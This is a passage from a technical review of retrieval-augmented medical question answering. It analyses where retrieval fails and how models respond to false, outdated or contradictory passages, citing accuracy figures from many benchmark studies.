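*SEMA-RAG* reports some large gains without the answer in the corpus, which count against this explanation. Its multi-step system searched only textbooks and StatPearls, yet raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score on PubMedQA from 38.4% to 59.2%. The higher score is only 4 points above what always giving the most common answer would achieve, so the system may mainly have made the model less likely to answer "maybe". That can't explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's rise from 68.5% to 88.2% on BioASQ, which has no "maybe" option. Gemini's baselines in this study look too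 low, which may exaggerate the gain, but the textbooks may also have contained more relevant background than this explanation implies.

Retrieval can also help more on exam questions than on literature questions. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), a system that searches and reasons in up to three rounds added 8.0 points on MedQA and 6.8 on MedMCQA. The published average implies gains of only about 4 points on PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. The model averaged 72.8% without retrieval, which left much room for improvement. As with i-MedRAG, the extra rounds may also have helped it reason.

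Qwen2.5-72B has the opposite problem. In the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, it did no better on PubMedQA even when given passages that another model had judged sufficient, so c in the formula was no higher than b. Unless the other model judged the passages too generously, Qwen made poor use of the evidence.

A more direct test would be to ask a model each exam question several times without documents, to separate the questions it reliably gets right from those it gets right only some of the time by guessing. Experts would then mark which questions can be answered from the corpus. The gains should be concentrated in questions that can be answered from the corpus and that the model doesn't reliably get right without it. If the gains were just as large on other questions, or if unrelated passages of the same length produced them too, the explanation would be wrong.

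## Where the retrieval process loses the right answer

A model can answer wrongly after retrieval because the search found nothing useful, the model overlooked a useful passage, or it reasoned badly from the right one. An accuracy score does not distinguish these failures. Of the 157 health care studies reviewed in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026), only 47 tested the search separately from the answers.

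The expert evaluation of November 2025 tested each stage in the most detail. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the retrieved passages, the citations and the finished answers. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant.

### What the search returned

The researchers used 200 questions, half asked by patients on an online consultation service and half taken from a preparation site for the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers. The search used MedCPT embeddings and returned 16 passages per question from PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks, Wikipedia and a collection of clinical guidelines.

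The experts counted a passage as relevant only if it helped to support one of the question's must-have statements, so a passage on the right disease could still be judged irrelevant. For the patient questions, these statements came from doctors' written answers. For the exam questions, GPT-4o split the published explanation into separate facts and picked out the essential ones.

| Result of the search | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
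|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Questions whose top passage was irrelevant | 63% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Must-have statements covered by the passages | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Exam questions, which include long patient histories, did worse on every measure. Short questions can cause different errors. When someone asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

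On average, 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 per question. Nearly a third of the questions had no relevant passages, so the rest averaged about five.

### What the models cited

Both models had to cite their sources, so the experts could trace which passages the models used. GPT-4o cited 4.4 retrieved passages per answer, of which 1.8 were relevant. Llama cited 2.8, of which 1.2 were relevant.

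Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Precision, the share of cited passages that were relevant, was 41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama. Choosing passages at random would give about 22%, so both models could tell relevant from irrelevant text to some extent.

Recall, the share of relevant passages that a model cited, was 49% for GPT-4o and 28% for Llama. Low recall matters when a passage the model didn't cite holds a fact missing from the answer. When several passages make the same point, the model needs only one of them.

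Llama also added references that matched none of the retrieved passages. These made up 38% of its citations, and the researchers could not find 77% of them online. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10% and 13%.

### What reached the answers

Neither model's answers improved with retrieval on any of the four overall measures.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of factual error, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
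| Change with retrieval | −6.0 points | −1.0 |
| Change in the share of statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Change in the share of answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Change in the share of must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o's two factuality results can both be correct, because an answer with even one false statement is not error-free, so a small drop in the accuracy of individual statements can cause a larger drop in the share of error-free answers. If answers contained ten independent statements, each with a 96.2% chance of being true, about 68% of the answers would be error-free. If that chance fell by 1.6 points to 94.6%, only about 57% would be.

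The 6-point fall is 12 answers out of 200. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 12 is significant only if retrieval changed the verdict on 37 answers or fewer. Some verdicts would have changed even without retrieval, because the researchers ran both models with some randomness. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another about factuality. The results are therefore better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it made GPT-4o's answers less factual.

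Individual answers show how a passage can mislead without being false. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the patient. When asked for the safest single dose of Advil, it said 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that dose. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models described the length of the illness without retrieval, but described the length of the flu season when given passages about past epidemics.

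### Following an average question through the stages

Suppose a question's answer needs six must-have statements, a number invented for this example. If the averages hold, the search returns 16 passages, of which three or four are relevant, and together they support two of the six statements. The model has to supply the other four from its own knowledge.

For statements that the passages did not support, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 64.2% without retrieval to 62.1% with it. Llama's fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. Coverage rose for statements whose supporting passage the model cited, from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. If the model cites the right passages for both supported statements, its answer will contain on average:

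| Must-have statements in the answer | GPT-4o without | GPT-4o with | Llama without | Llama with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the four that no passage supports | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| From the two that a passage supports | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Total out of six | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Even in this favorable case, Llama loses more on the statements that the search missed than it gains on those it found. The search missed two thirds of all must-have statements, so the 6.5-point loss on those accounts for most of Llama's overall loss of 5.4 points. The model seems to build its answer around the passages and leave out facts it would otherwise have mentioned.

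Coverage also fell when a retrieved passage supported a statement but the model did not cite it, from 65.3% to 60.6% for GPT-4o and from 57.2% to 56.0% for Llama. The researchers suggest that other passages distracted the models. However, they grouped these statements by what each model did after retrieval, and a model that cites a passage has usually written down what it contains, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of citing the right passage. The unsupported group does not have this problem because it depends only on the search.

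### Why irrelevant passages hurt the small model more

The experts also checked whether each statement was true and what kind of source the model cited for it.

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o, true statements | Llama 3.1 8B, true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| The model's own reference | 96.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o was almost as accurate with an irrelevant passage as with a relevant one, while Llama was 8.3 points less accurate with an irrelevant passage. This is likely because GPT-4o has enough medical knowledge to write a true statement whatever passage it cites, while Llama has less and depends more on the passage.

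As the last row shows, Llama's statements were true about as often when it cited an irrelevant passage as when it supplied its own reference. Llama may therefore have relied on its own knowledge when the passage was irrelevant, rather than being misled by the passage. The questions with poor search results may also have been harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the model on the same question twice, once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one.

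### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

The same researchers then tried two fixes. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' 3,200 relevance judgments and used it to remove irrelevant passages. They also had the answering model work through each question step by step and choose an option, then searched with that reasoning instead of the original question.

Only about 59% of the passages the trained filter kept were relevant, and it discarded about a third of the relevant ones. GPT-4o, used as the filter without that training, discarded two thirds of the relevant passages. Rewriting the query raised the share of relevant passages on MedQA from 13% to 32%, but the filter, not the experts, judged their relevance.

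The researchers tested both repairs on up to 500 questions from each of five exam sets. One set, MMLU-Pro, is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. They tried six passage counts, from 1 to 32. The two middle columns below are averages over those six counts, calculated from Llama's published scores.

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Both repairs | Both repairs, best setting |
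|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 65.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |
| MMLU, medical part | 73.8% | 73.9% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 62.0% | 58.4% | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.7% | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 21.8% |

The largest gain in the paper is 12 points on MedMCQA, from 52.8% to 64.8%. Ordinary retrieval with the same 32 passages already scored 62.0%, so most of that gain came from retrieval rather than from the repairs. The repairs mattered more on MedQA, where they turned an average loss of 2 points into an average gain of more than 5.

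Query rewriting helped more than filtering on long questions but less on short ones. On MedQA, whose questions contain long patient stories, rewriting alone added 5.5 points to ordinary retrieval and filtering alone added 3. On MedMCQA, whose questions are much shorter, filtering added 4 points and rewriting less than 2. The smaller gain from rewriting is roughly what one would expect, since a short question has little narrative to remove.

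Together, the two repairs raised Llama's MedQA scores more than switching to a better search method did. With 32 passages, the scores ranged from 63.6% to 69.6% across three search methods without the repairs, and from 74.0% to 76.0% with both.

GPT-4o gained less. Its best settings added 6.6 points on MedXpertQA and 3.4 on MedMCQA, but nothing on the two MMLU sets or on MedQA, where it already scored 92.2% without retrieval. Most of Llama's gains would remain significant after a strict correction for having tried six settings, but neither of GPT-4o's would (p = 0.027 and 0.013).

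### Queries that inherit the model's mistake

The expert evaluation offers little protection against a wrong first answer because the search engine receives only the model's reasoning, which leaves out any finding the model overlooked.

Llama got about a third of MedQA questions wrong without retrieval, so many of its rewritten queries probably started from a wrong answer. Its accuracy still rose, which suggests that better searches on other questions helped more than these queries hurt. The net effect could be worse for a weaker model or a rarer disease.

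*Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports large losses in accuracy with HyDE, a method that drafts a hypothetical answer and searches for passages that resemble it. Compared with an ordinary search, HyDE lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on BioASQ from 74.3% to 48.4%, though it raised accuracy on MedQA from 46.0% to 51.6%. Kim and colleagues argue that a draft based on a plausible wrong answer pulls the search towards that answer, and that the method has no way to correct this.

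Their remedy imitates the way doctors rule out similar diseases. A language model describes both the likely answer, H⁺, and the most plausible wrong one, H⁻. The system then scores each document d by

S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ × sim(d, H⁻)

where sim measures how closely two embeddings match and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers and λ = 1, that a passage on the patient's real disease scores 0.80 for H⁺ and 0.60 for H⁻, while a passage on a similar disease scores 0.82 and 0.85. A search with H⁺ alone would rank the wrong passage first. After the subtraction, the right passage scores 0.20 and the wrong one −0.03.

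If the two descriptions are nearly identical, the subtraction also removes useful evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore reduce λ as the descriptions become more alike, which raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points over a fixed penalty. But this doesn't help if the model has confused the two diseases. In the example above, swapping H⁺ and H⁻ gives the right passage a score of −0.20 and the wrong one 0.03, so the penalty pushes the right passage further down the list.

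With a fixed penalty, the method scored 53.1% on MedQA and 80.7% on BioASQ with Gemma, the best results in the comparison. These scores don't show that retrieval helped, because the main comparison has no condition without it. The search could also have passed on knowledge from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that saw the answer options when it wrote the descriptions. Some baselines look faulty too, such as Llama 3 8B with an ordinary search, which scored 41.8% on BioASQ's yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

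*HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on the model's first guess by searching three times. The model searches for support for the guess, for facts that separate the leading options, and for the meaning of the main findings in the question. It then writes the final answer without seeing its earlier guess. In one example, the question was which disease causes severe anaemia at birth. The model first guessed wrong, but corrected itself after the second and third searches returned information on when the symptoms of each disease begin.

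Across four models, HYPER averaged 75.0% on MedQA, compared with 71.0% for chain-of-thought prompting and 69.1% for a single search. A language model judged the retrieved text useful for reaching the right answer in 82% of cases, up from 30% with a single search. Accuracy was only 5.9 points higher than with a single search, so most of the newly useful text did not change whether the answer was correct.

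This is probably because a correct first guess retrieves text that supports an answer the model would have given anyway. The share of useful text rose with the model's ability, from 73% for the weakest model to 90% for the strongest. Measures of search quality can overstate what a rewritten query adds, because part of the improvement comes from the model's own knowledge.

### Dividing the blame between search and reasoning

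Two other teams read through wrong answers and assigned each a cause. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* describes MedVRAG, which searches about 350,000 images of pages from research articles and can rewrite its query twice. *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) studies certification questions for ambulance crews.

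| Cause of the wrong answer | MedVRAG, on MedQA | Emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Search found nothing relevant | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Filter removed the relevant page | 19.7% | not used |
| Rewritten query went off topic | 14.9% | not used |
| Model reasoned wrongly from relevant text | 29.5% | 42.4% |
| Model used irrelevant text instead of relevant text | not used | 20.3% |
| Model misread the question | not used | 15.3% |
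| Model rejected every option | not used | 1.7% |

Problems in finding and filtering text account for 70.5% of MedVRAG's errors but only 20.3% of those made by Ge and colleagues' emergency medicine system. Much of this difference comes from the corpora. MedVRAG answered licensing-exam questions from research articles, while Ge and colleagues built their corpus from teaching materials for ambulance crews. They also analyzed a version of their system that received the correct subject area for each question, which made the search easier. Their answering model was smaller, with 4 billion parameters against 32 billion, and probably made more reasoning mistakes, which would lower the share of errors due to retrieval.

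One of the misread questions asked for the age cutoff for using an automated defibrillator on a patient. The model interpreted this as the minimum age for operating the device and chose 18 years instead of 1. Retrieving a passage about defibrillators might not have prevented this error.

Both classifications are rough. One person assigned the causes of MedVRAG's errors. A page also counts as found if it ranks among the top 100, although the answering model sees only ten page images and 20 short summaries. Some errors blamed on reasoning may therefore involve pages that the model never saw. Ge and colleagues report sampling 50 of their system's 661 errors, but their percentages correspond to 59 labels, so some errors may have received more than one.

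When the search misses the right page and the model answers wrongly, the search may not have caused the error, because the model might have answered wrongly even with that page. Oracle retrieval, which gives the model the right page directly, can test this.

MedVRAG also suggests that evidence can be lost before the search begins. Most systems convert documents to plain text, which can scramble tables and separate a heading from the text below it. Replacing text passages with page images raised average accuracy by 1.0 point across four question sets. In a sample of 100 MedQA questions that the full system answered correctly and the text version did not, the decisive evidence was in a table for 39, in a figure for 20, and in text whose layout mattered for the other 41. The 1-point gain comes from a single run, and the image version also received page summaries, so the images may not account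 for the whole gain.

### Right answers without the right passage

As the radiology study showed, a system can also answer correctly after a failed search. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) therefore checks the search and the answer separately. A program tests whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer, and a language model scores how closely the response follows that text. The two results put each response into one of four groups.

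They applied this to 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care. Llama 3.1 8B answered 35% correctly without documents, 54% with the whole guideline and 71% with three retrieved passages. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Response follows the passages | Response does not follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the answer | 29 (49.2%) | 5 (8.5%) |
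| Passages lack the answer | 20 (33.9%) | 5 (8.5%) |

The table records whether a response follows the passages, not whether it is correct, so it doesn't show that the 20 responses in the lower left are what Sivakumar and colleagues call "lucky guesses", meaning correct answers without support. Of the 59 responses, 49 followed the passages but only about 42 were correct, so at least seven of the 49 must have been wrong.

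Comparing the totals gives a safer estimate. The passages contained the answer to 34 questions and the model answered about 42 correctly, so at least eight correct answers had no support in the retrieved text. That estimate could be too high if the program missed answers that the passages worded differently.

The three passages retrieved for each question were also sometimes redundant. The first two overlapped substantially for 22% of the questions, and the second was the only passage to contain the answer for just 6.8%. A developer could fix this by choosing passages that differ from one another. For the five questions where the model was given the answer but did not use it, the prompt or the model would have to change.

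## When the retrieved text is wrong, outdated or contradictory

Retrieval can correct a model only if the model accepts text that conflicts with what it learned in training. But such a model will sometimes replace a correct answer with a false one from a retrieved passage. A model that always kept its original answer would avoid these errors, but it would gain nothing from retrieval, and its answers would become outdated as medical advice changed.

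Ideally, a model would follow correct passages and ignore wrong ones. Wrong or outdated passages are harder to ignore than true but irrelevant ones, because they often answer the exact question.

### The effect of one false sentence

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) paired 10,932 medical questions with plausible false claims, each supporting a wrong option. Across 11 model configurations, adding one false claim lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of 89 items and judged that the answer marked correct was still correct in 84%. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from questions where the added claim made another answer defensible.

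Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the effects of adding true and false sentences to 8,627 medical exam questions. They tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 (R1-14B), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-5.4. Each model answered every question with no added text and with each of four added sentences. Two sentences made a clinical claim, one true and one false. The other two only stated that an answer option was correct, one naming the right option and the other a wrong one.

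| Model | No added text | False clinical claim | False assertion | Either true sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 47.4% | 19.6% | 13.4% | above 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.4% | 42.4% | 29.5% | above 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% | above 88% |

Because R1-14B tended to follow added text, its score fell 28 points when the clinical claim was false and rose more than 40 points when it was true. The gain is larger than a textbook passage would normally produce, because the true sentences directly supported or named the right option.

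These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a source has to be. Let c be a model's accuracy without added text, t its accuracy with a true claim and f its accuracy with a false one. If a share r of the claims is true, adding them raises average accuracy when

r > (c − f)/(t − f)

With t set at 88%, the threshold is about 41% for R1-14B, 53% for GPT-OSS-120B and 56% for GPT-5.4. The real thresholds are slightly lower, since t was above 88%. GPT-5.4 resisted false claims best but still needs the most reliable source, because true claims help it least. The calculation also gives equal weight to correcting an error and introducing one, though the two may not matter equally to a patient.

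The size of the effect varies with the test. A false claim overturned 36% of GPT-5.4's correct answers in the original MedMisBench experiment, but only 19% in this experiment, which used a different prompt and a narrower set of questions. Some correct answers also change by chance. On a subset of 444 questions that R1-14B had first answered correctly, it got 20.5% wrong when asked again with nothing added, and 73.9% wrong when a false clinical claim was added.

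A false assertion raised the share of GPT-5.4's answers that chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from a guideline or another authority, and by 4 points when it seemed to come from the patient. This is a concern for retrieval because prompts such as the one in MIRAGE present passages as reference material.

### How a false claim enters the reasoning

Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined where in the model's reasoning the false sentences took effect. They selected 40 chains of reasoning in which R1-14B reached the false answer without mentioning the added sentence. In half of them the added sentence was a false clinical claim, and in the other half it was a false assertion. They cut each chain at regular points and attached the part before each cut to the original question, without the added sentence. The model then completed the answer 30 times from each point.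 Any remaining tendency to choose the wrong option had to come from the partial reasoning.

The wrong option typically became more likely than not about 35% of the way through the reasoning with false clinical claims, and about 72% of the way through with bare assertions. Linzmayer and Elhadad infer that a false fact shapes the reasoning early, while an asserted answer acts closer to the conclusion. The evidence is limited to one small model and 40 selected chains, with no comparison to normal reasoning, in which a model may reach its answer late anyway.

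A retrieved passage usually supplies facts rather than the letter of an answer, so it is more like the false clinical claims than the bare assertions. The false claims were also easier to notice in a subset of 1,153 questions. When a model's final response didn't mention the false claim, the model had chosen the wrong option in only 2% to 15% of cases, compared with 61% to 88% for bare assertions. A false fact from a passage will therefore often be visible in the answer, where later checks can catch it.

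### When guidelines change

Few medical documents contain deliberate falsehoods, but many contain advice that has since changed. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such changes with a benchmark called ConflictMedQA (DriftMedQA in one version of the paper). The researchers took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote an incompatible "outdated" version of each, for instance by changing an age limit or a drug. A language model turned these into 4,290 patient scenarios, half with the current advice and half with the altered version. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

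GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Averaging the two rates gives scores of 65% and 60%, not far above the 50% a model would get by endorsing everything.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = pairs with both versions endorsed / pairs with at least one endorsed

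Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, 0.34, but this doesn't mean it knew the guidelines best, because a model that rejects most advice rarely endorses two conflicting versions. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the altered advice, but its overall score was at most 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice.

The researchers then gave the models the two closest recommendations from a collection of only current advice. Retrieval helped every model they tested it on to endorse current advice, but it made Ministral-8B and Llama 3 8B worse at rejecting the altered versions. Ministral's conflict ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.40 and Llama's from 0.45 to 0.70. The search found the right recommendation for 92% of scenarios, so missing evidence can't explain most of this decline. The altered advice often differed from the retrieved text by a single number or condition, so the models may have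 treated that text as support for it.

The second remedy was preference training. Wu and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of responses to favor the one endorsing the correct advice over the one endorsing the incorrect advice. For Llama 3 8B, training alone lowered the conflict ratio only slightly, to 0.43. Training combined with retrieval lowered it to 0.26 for Llama and 0.10 for Ministral, and gave all three models their best overall scores.

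However, the models were trained until they had memorized all 195 pairs, and the test scenarios used the same recommendations. The result shows that a trained model can apply memorized advice to new patient stories, but not that it can handle the next guideline change without more training. The altered advice was also invented, so a model might never have seen it presented as real guidance. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* avoids this problem by drawing its questions from successive versions of real guidelines.

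### Outdated documents in the collection

Wu and colleagues kept old advice out of their collection, which a hospital may be unable to do. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested what happens when the search returns old advice. They collected 317 real reversals from official sources, 87 of them in medicine. One was the withdrawal of routine beta-blockers for heart attack patients whose hearts still pump normally. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval.

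When given a neutrally worded outdated document, Llama 3.1 abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 abandoned 37%. These rates roughly doubled, to 66% and 75%, when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Developers often add such instructions to stop a model from relying on memory. When given up-to-date documents, the models gave the current answer in 97% to 100% of trials.

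Strong models were also affected. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. This probably reflects both overreliance on the document and the instruction to follow it, which the main experiments used. The documents were also very short, giving little more than a year and a recommended approach, whereas a full guideline might contain more clues to its age.

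In a further test of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

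A hospital could therefore benefit more from recording when each recommendation expired than when it was published. But someone has to maintain those records, and a new guideline may replace only part of an old one. According to *SentryLine* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for changing cancer guidelines, no earlier clinical system detects superseded recommendations.

Filtering by date before the model sees the text is simpler but less effective. Ahmed and colleagues used a reranker to score one current and two outdated documents on relevance and recency. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could rank outdated documents higher. Recency is also an imperfect guide, since an older guideline may still be in force when a newer but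 weaker study appears.

### Research papers that disagree

Research papers can contradict one another even when none of them is outdated. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, studied this with questions about 1,476 medicines, such as whether a drug has side effects. The reference answers came from consumer leaflets published by Australia's medicines regulator. For each question, the researchers gathered up to 20 PubMed abstracts from different years between 1975 and 2025.

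To measure contradiction, they first matched sentences on similar subjects in each pair of abstracts. A classifier then estimated the probability P that one sentence contradicted the other, and the highest value became the score for the pair:

contradiction(a, b) = max P(sentence in a contradicts sentence in b)

Each abstract's score was the average of its scores against all the other abstracts for the same question. Five models then answered using the five abstracts most similar to the question, the five most contradictory or the five least contradictory. The table shows the word overlap between the answers and the leaflets, measured by ROUGE-1 and averaged over the five models.

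| Abstracts supplied | Average ROUGE-1 | Change from most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question | 0.131 | |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 | −9% |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 | −13% |

Javadi and colleagues report an average loss of 18.2% with contradictory abstracts, but their published scores give 12% to 13%, depending on the averaging method. Contradiction can't explain most of that loss, because the least contradictory abstracts also caused a loss of about 9%. Both sets were chosen without the similarity ranking, so they probably contained less relevant text. They also lacked the ranking's weighting toward newer papers. The contradictory set scored less than 4% below the least contradictory one, and that difference measures word overlap rather than medical correctness.

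Before 2000, most abstracts had low contradiction scores, while from 2010 onwards about half or more scored above 0.6. Javadi and colleagues attribute this rise to the growth of research and the overturning of earlier consensus. Longer abstracts could produce the same trend, because the score is the maximum over all matched sentences, and more sentences give more chances of a high value. Two trials can also seem to disagree because they studied different doses or patients.

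Medical training may help a model deal with conflicting sources, but the evidence is mixed. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models correct, incorrect and contradictory documents, and concluded that fine-tuned biomedical models are strong partly because they use correct context while resisting incorrect context. In the experiment by Javadi and colleagues, however, contradictory abstracts lowered the ROUGE-1 score of the medical model Med-LLaMA3 by 14% and that of the general model Falcon3 by only 4%.

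### Limiting the search to trusted sites

Developers can also exclude unreliable sources before the search begins. Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this on 130 neurology questions, half factual and half about patient cases. They used three language models from Perplexity that search the web. Each model first searched the open web, then only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it.

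| System | Correct, open web | Correct, neurology sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence answered 82.5% of questions correctly. Restricting the search improved Sonar, the cheapest model, nearly as much as upgrading to Sonar-Pro on the open web did, and reduced Sonar's wrong answers by about a third. For the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so most of their gain came from turning inaccurate answers into correct ones.

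Source quality seemed to matter less for the stronger models. When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog or news site, its odds of a higher rating were half as large. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings were not significantly related to its sources. The link for Sonar may not be entirely causal, since a question that professional sites cover poorly could lead to both worse sources and a worse answer.

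The test favored restricted search because the questions came from guidelines by the same academy whose sites the models searched. Masanneck and colleagues point out this overlap and suggest repeating the test with European neurology guidelines. A restricted search would fail on questions that the chosen guidelines don't cover, such as the rare cases in OGCareBench. The experiment had no condition without retrieval, so it shows how much the choice of sources matters, but not how much retrieval itself adds.

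### Weighing sources against each other

Another approach keeps several sources and lets the model compare them. In a second MedMisBench test, Zhou and colleagues gave models a true claim for the right option and false claims for all the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, but models switched from correct to wrong answers in 18.7% of the cases they had originally got right. This rate was below 10% for the stronger commercial models but reached 52% for one of the others. A true source can therefore offset several false ones if the search finds it.

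CLEAR, the system by Wang and colleagues, uses explicit rules to resolve conflicts between answers. If the model's own answer matches the one from the local collection but the web answer differs, the system keeps the shared answer by default. It switches to the web answer only if another search aimed at the disagreement finds clear support for it. The system also labels web sources as high, medium or low quality according to their authority, date and type, and it can't choose a web answer that lacks enough good sources.

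The table shows results with OpenAI's o3-mini. NEJM-QA is a set of 655 questions from specialty board exams.

| Source of the answer | MedQA | PubMedQA | NEJM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 92.4% | 79.4% | 84.1% |
| Local collection | 92.1% | 82.0% | 80.8% |
| Web search | 87.8% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| All three, weighed by CLEAR | 92.7% | 81.6% | 85.0% |

Web search alone lowered accuracy on all three sets, by 4.3 points overall. For a strong model, the main benefit of CLEAR was protection from bad sources. It prevented the loss from web search, but accuracy was only 0.9 points higher than when the model answered from its own knowledge, a difference of about 21 of 2,428 questions.

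The smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained more, rising from 72.2% to 80.0% on MedQA and from 66.6% to 73.7% on NEJM-QA. Some of this gain may have come from GPT-4o, a stronger model that ran the web searches. On 126 internal medicine questions, CLEAR added 14 correct answers with GPT-4o's search but only 5 with Tavily, a separate search service.

Results on free-text questions varied more. On MedRBench, a set of patient cases taken from published reports, o3-mini's score rose from 71.3 to 82.4. The search found the original report for 60% of the diagnosis questions and 75% of the treatment questions, which would rarely be possible with a new patient. On the hard part of HealthBench, where answers in health conversations are scored against physicians' criteria, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers were already good and the added evidence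 interfered with them.

CLEAR uses at least five model calls, a local search and a web search per question, while a direct answer uses one model call. Conflicts can trigger further searches, but most leave the answer unchanged. With Qwen3.5-9B, the system ran 123 follow-up searches on the three exam and literature sets and accepted a revision after only 12. With these searches turned off, it gave about 22 fewer correct answers, a larger drop than the 12 revisions could explain. The rest of the difference must have come from searches that stopped a bad revision, or from chance differences between runs.

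The default rule can also fail when medical advice changes. A model and a textbook collection can agree because both predate a new guideline, so their agreement is not independent evidence. CLEAR can still accept the newer advice, but only if its web search finds a good source and the model identifies it as one.

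## Whether guideline retrieval reduces fabrication and makes answers checkable

Even where retrieval barely raises accuracy, it could reduce fabrication and make answers easier to check. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, argue that making answers easier to check will be the longest-lasting benefit. Better models may need less help to be accurate, but readers will still want to trace a recommendation to its source.

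Added drug information reduced fabrication in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), where a model reviewed the same 213 prescriptions with and without it. Without the information, the model raised 101 concerns, and reviewers judged 42 of them to be hallucinations. These were wrong dosing advice (19), interactions that the package inserts don't mention (16) and false indications (7). With the information, 10 of 94 concerns were hallucinations.

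The paired results are convincing. On 33 prescriptions, the model hallucinated without the drug information but not with it, and the reverse happened on one. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations involved drug interactions, mostly in patients taking more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several package inserts.

Fewer hallucinations and higher accuracy don't always go together. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a study of questions about radiology contrast media in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations. It also describes a study of antibiotics for preventing heart infections in which retrieval made two of three models less accurate.

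### Five models with and without a cancer guideline

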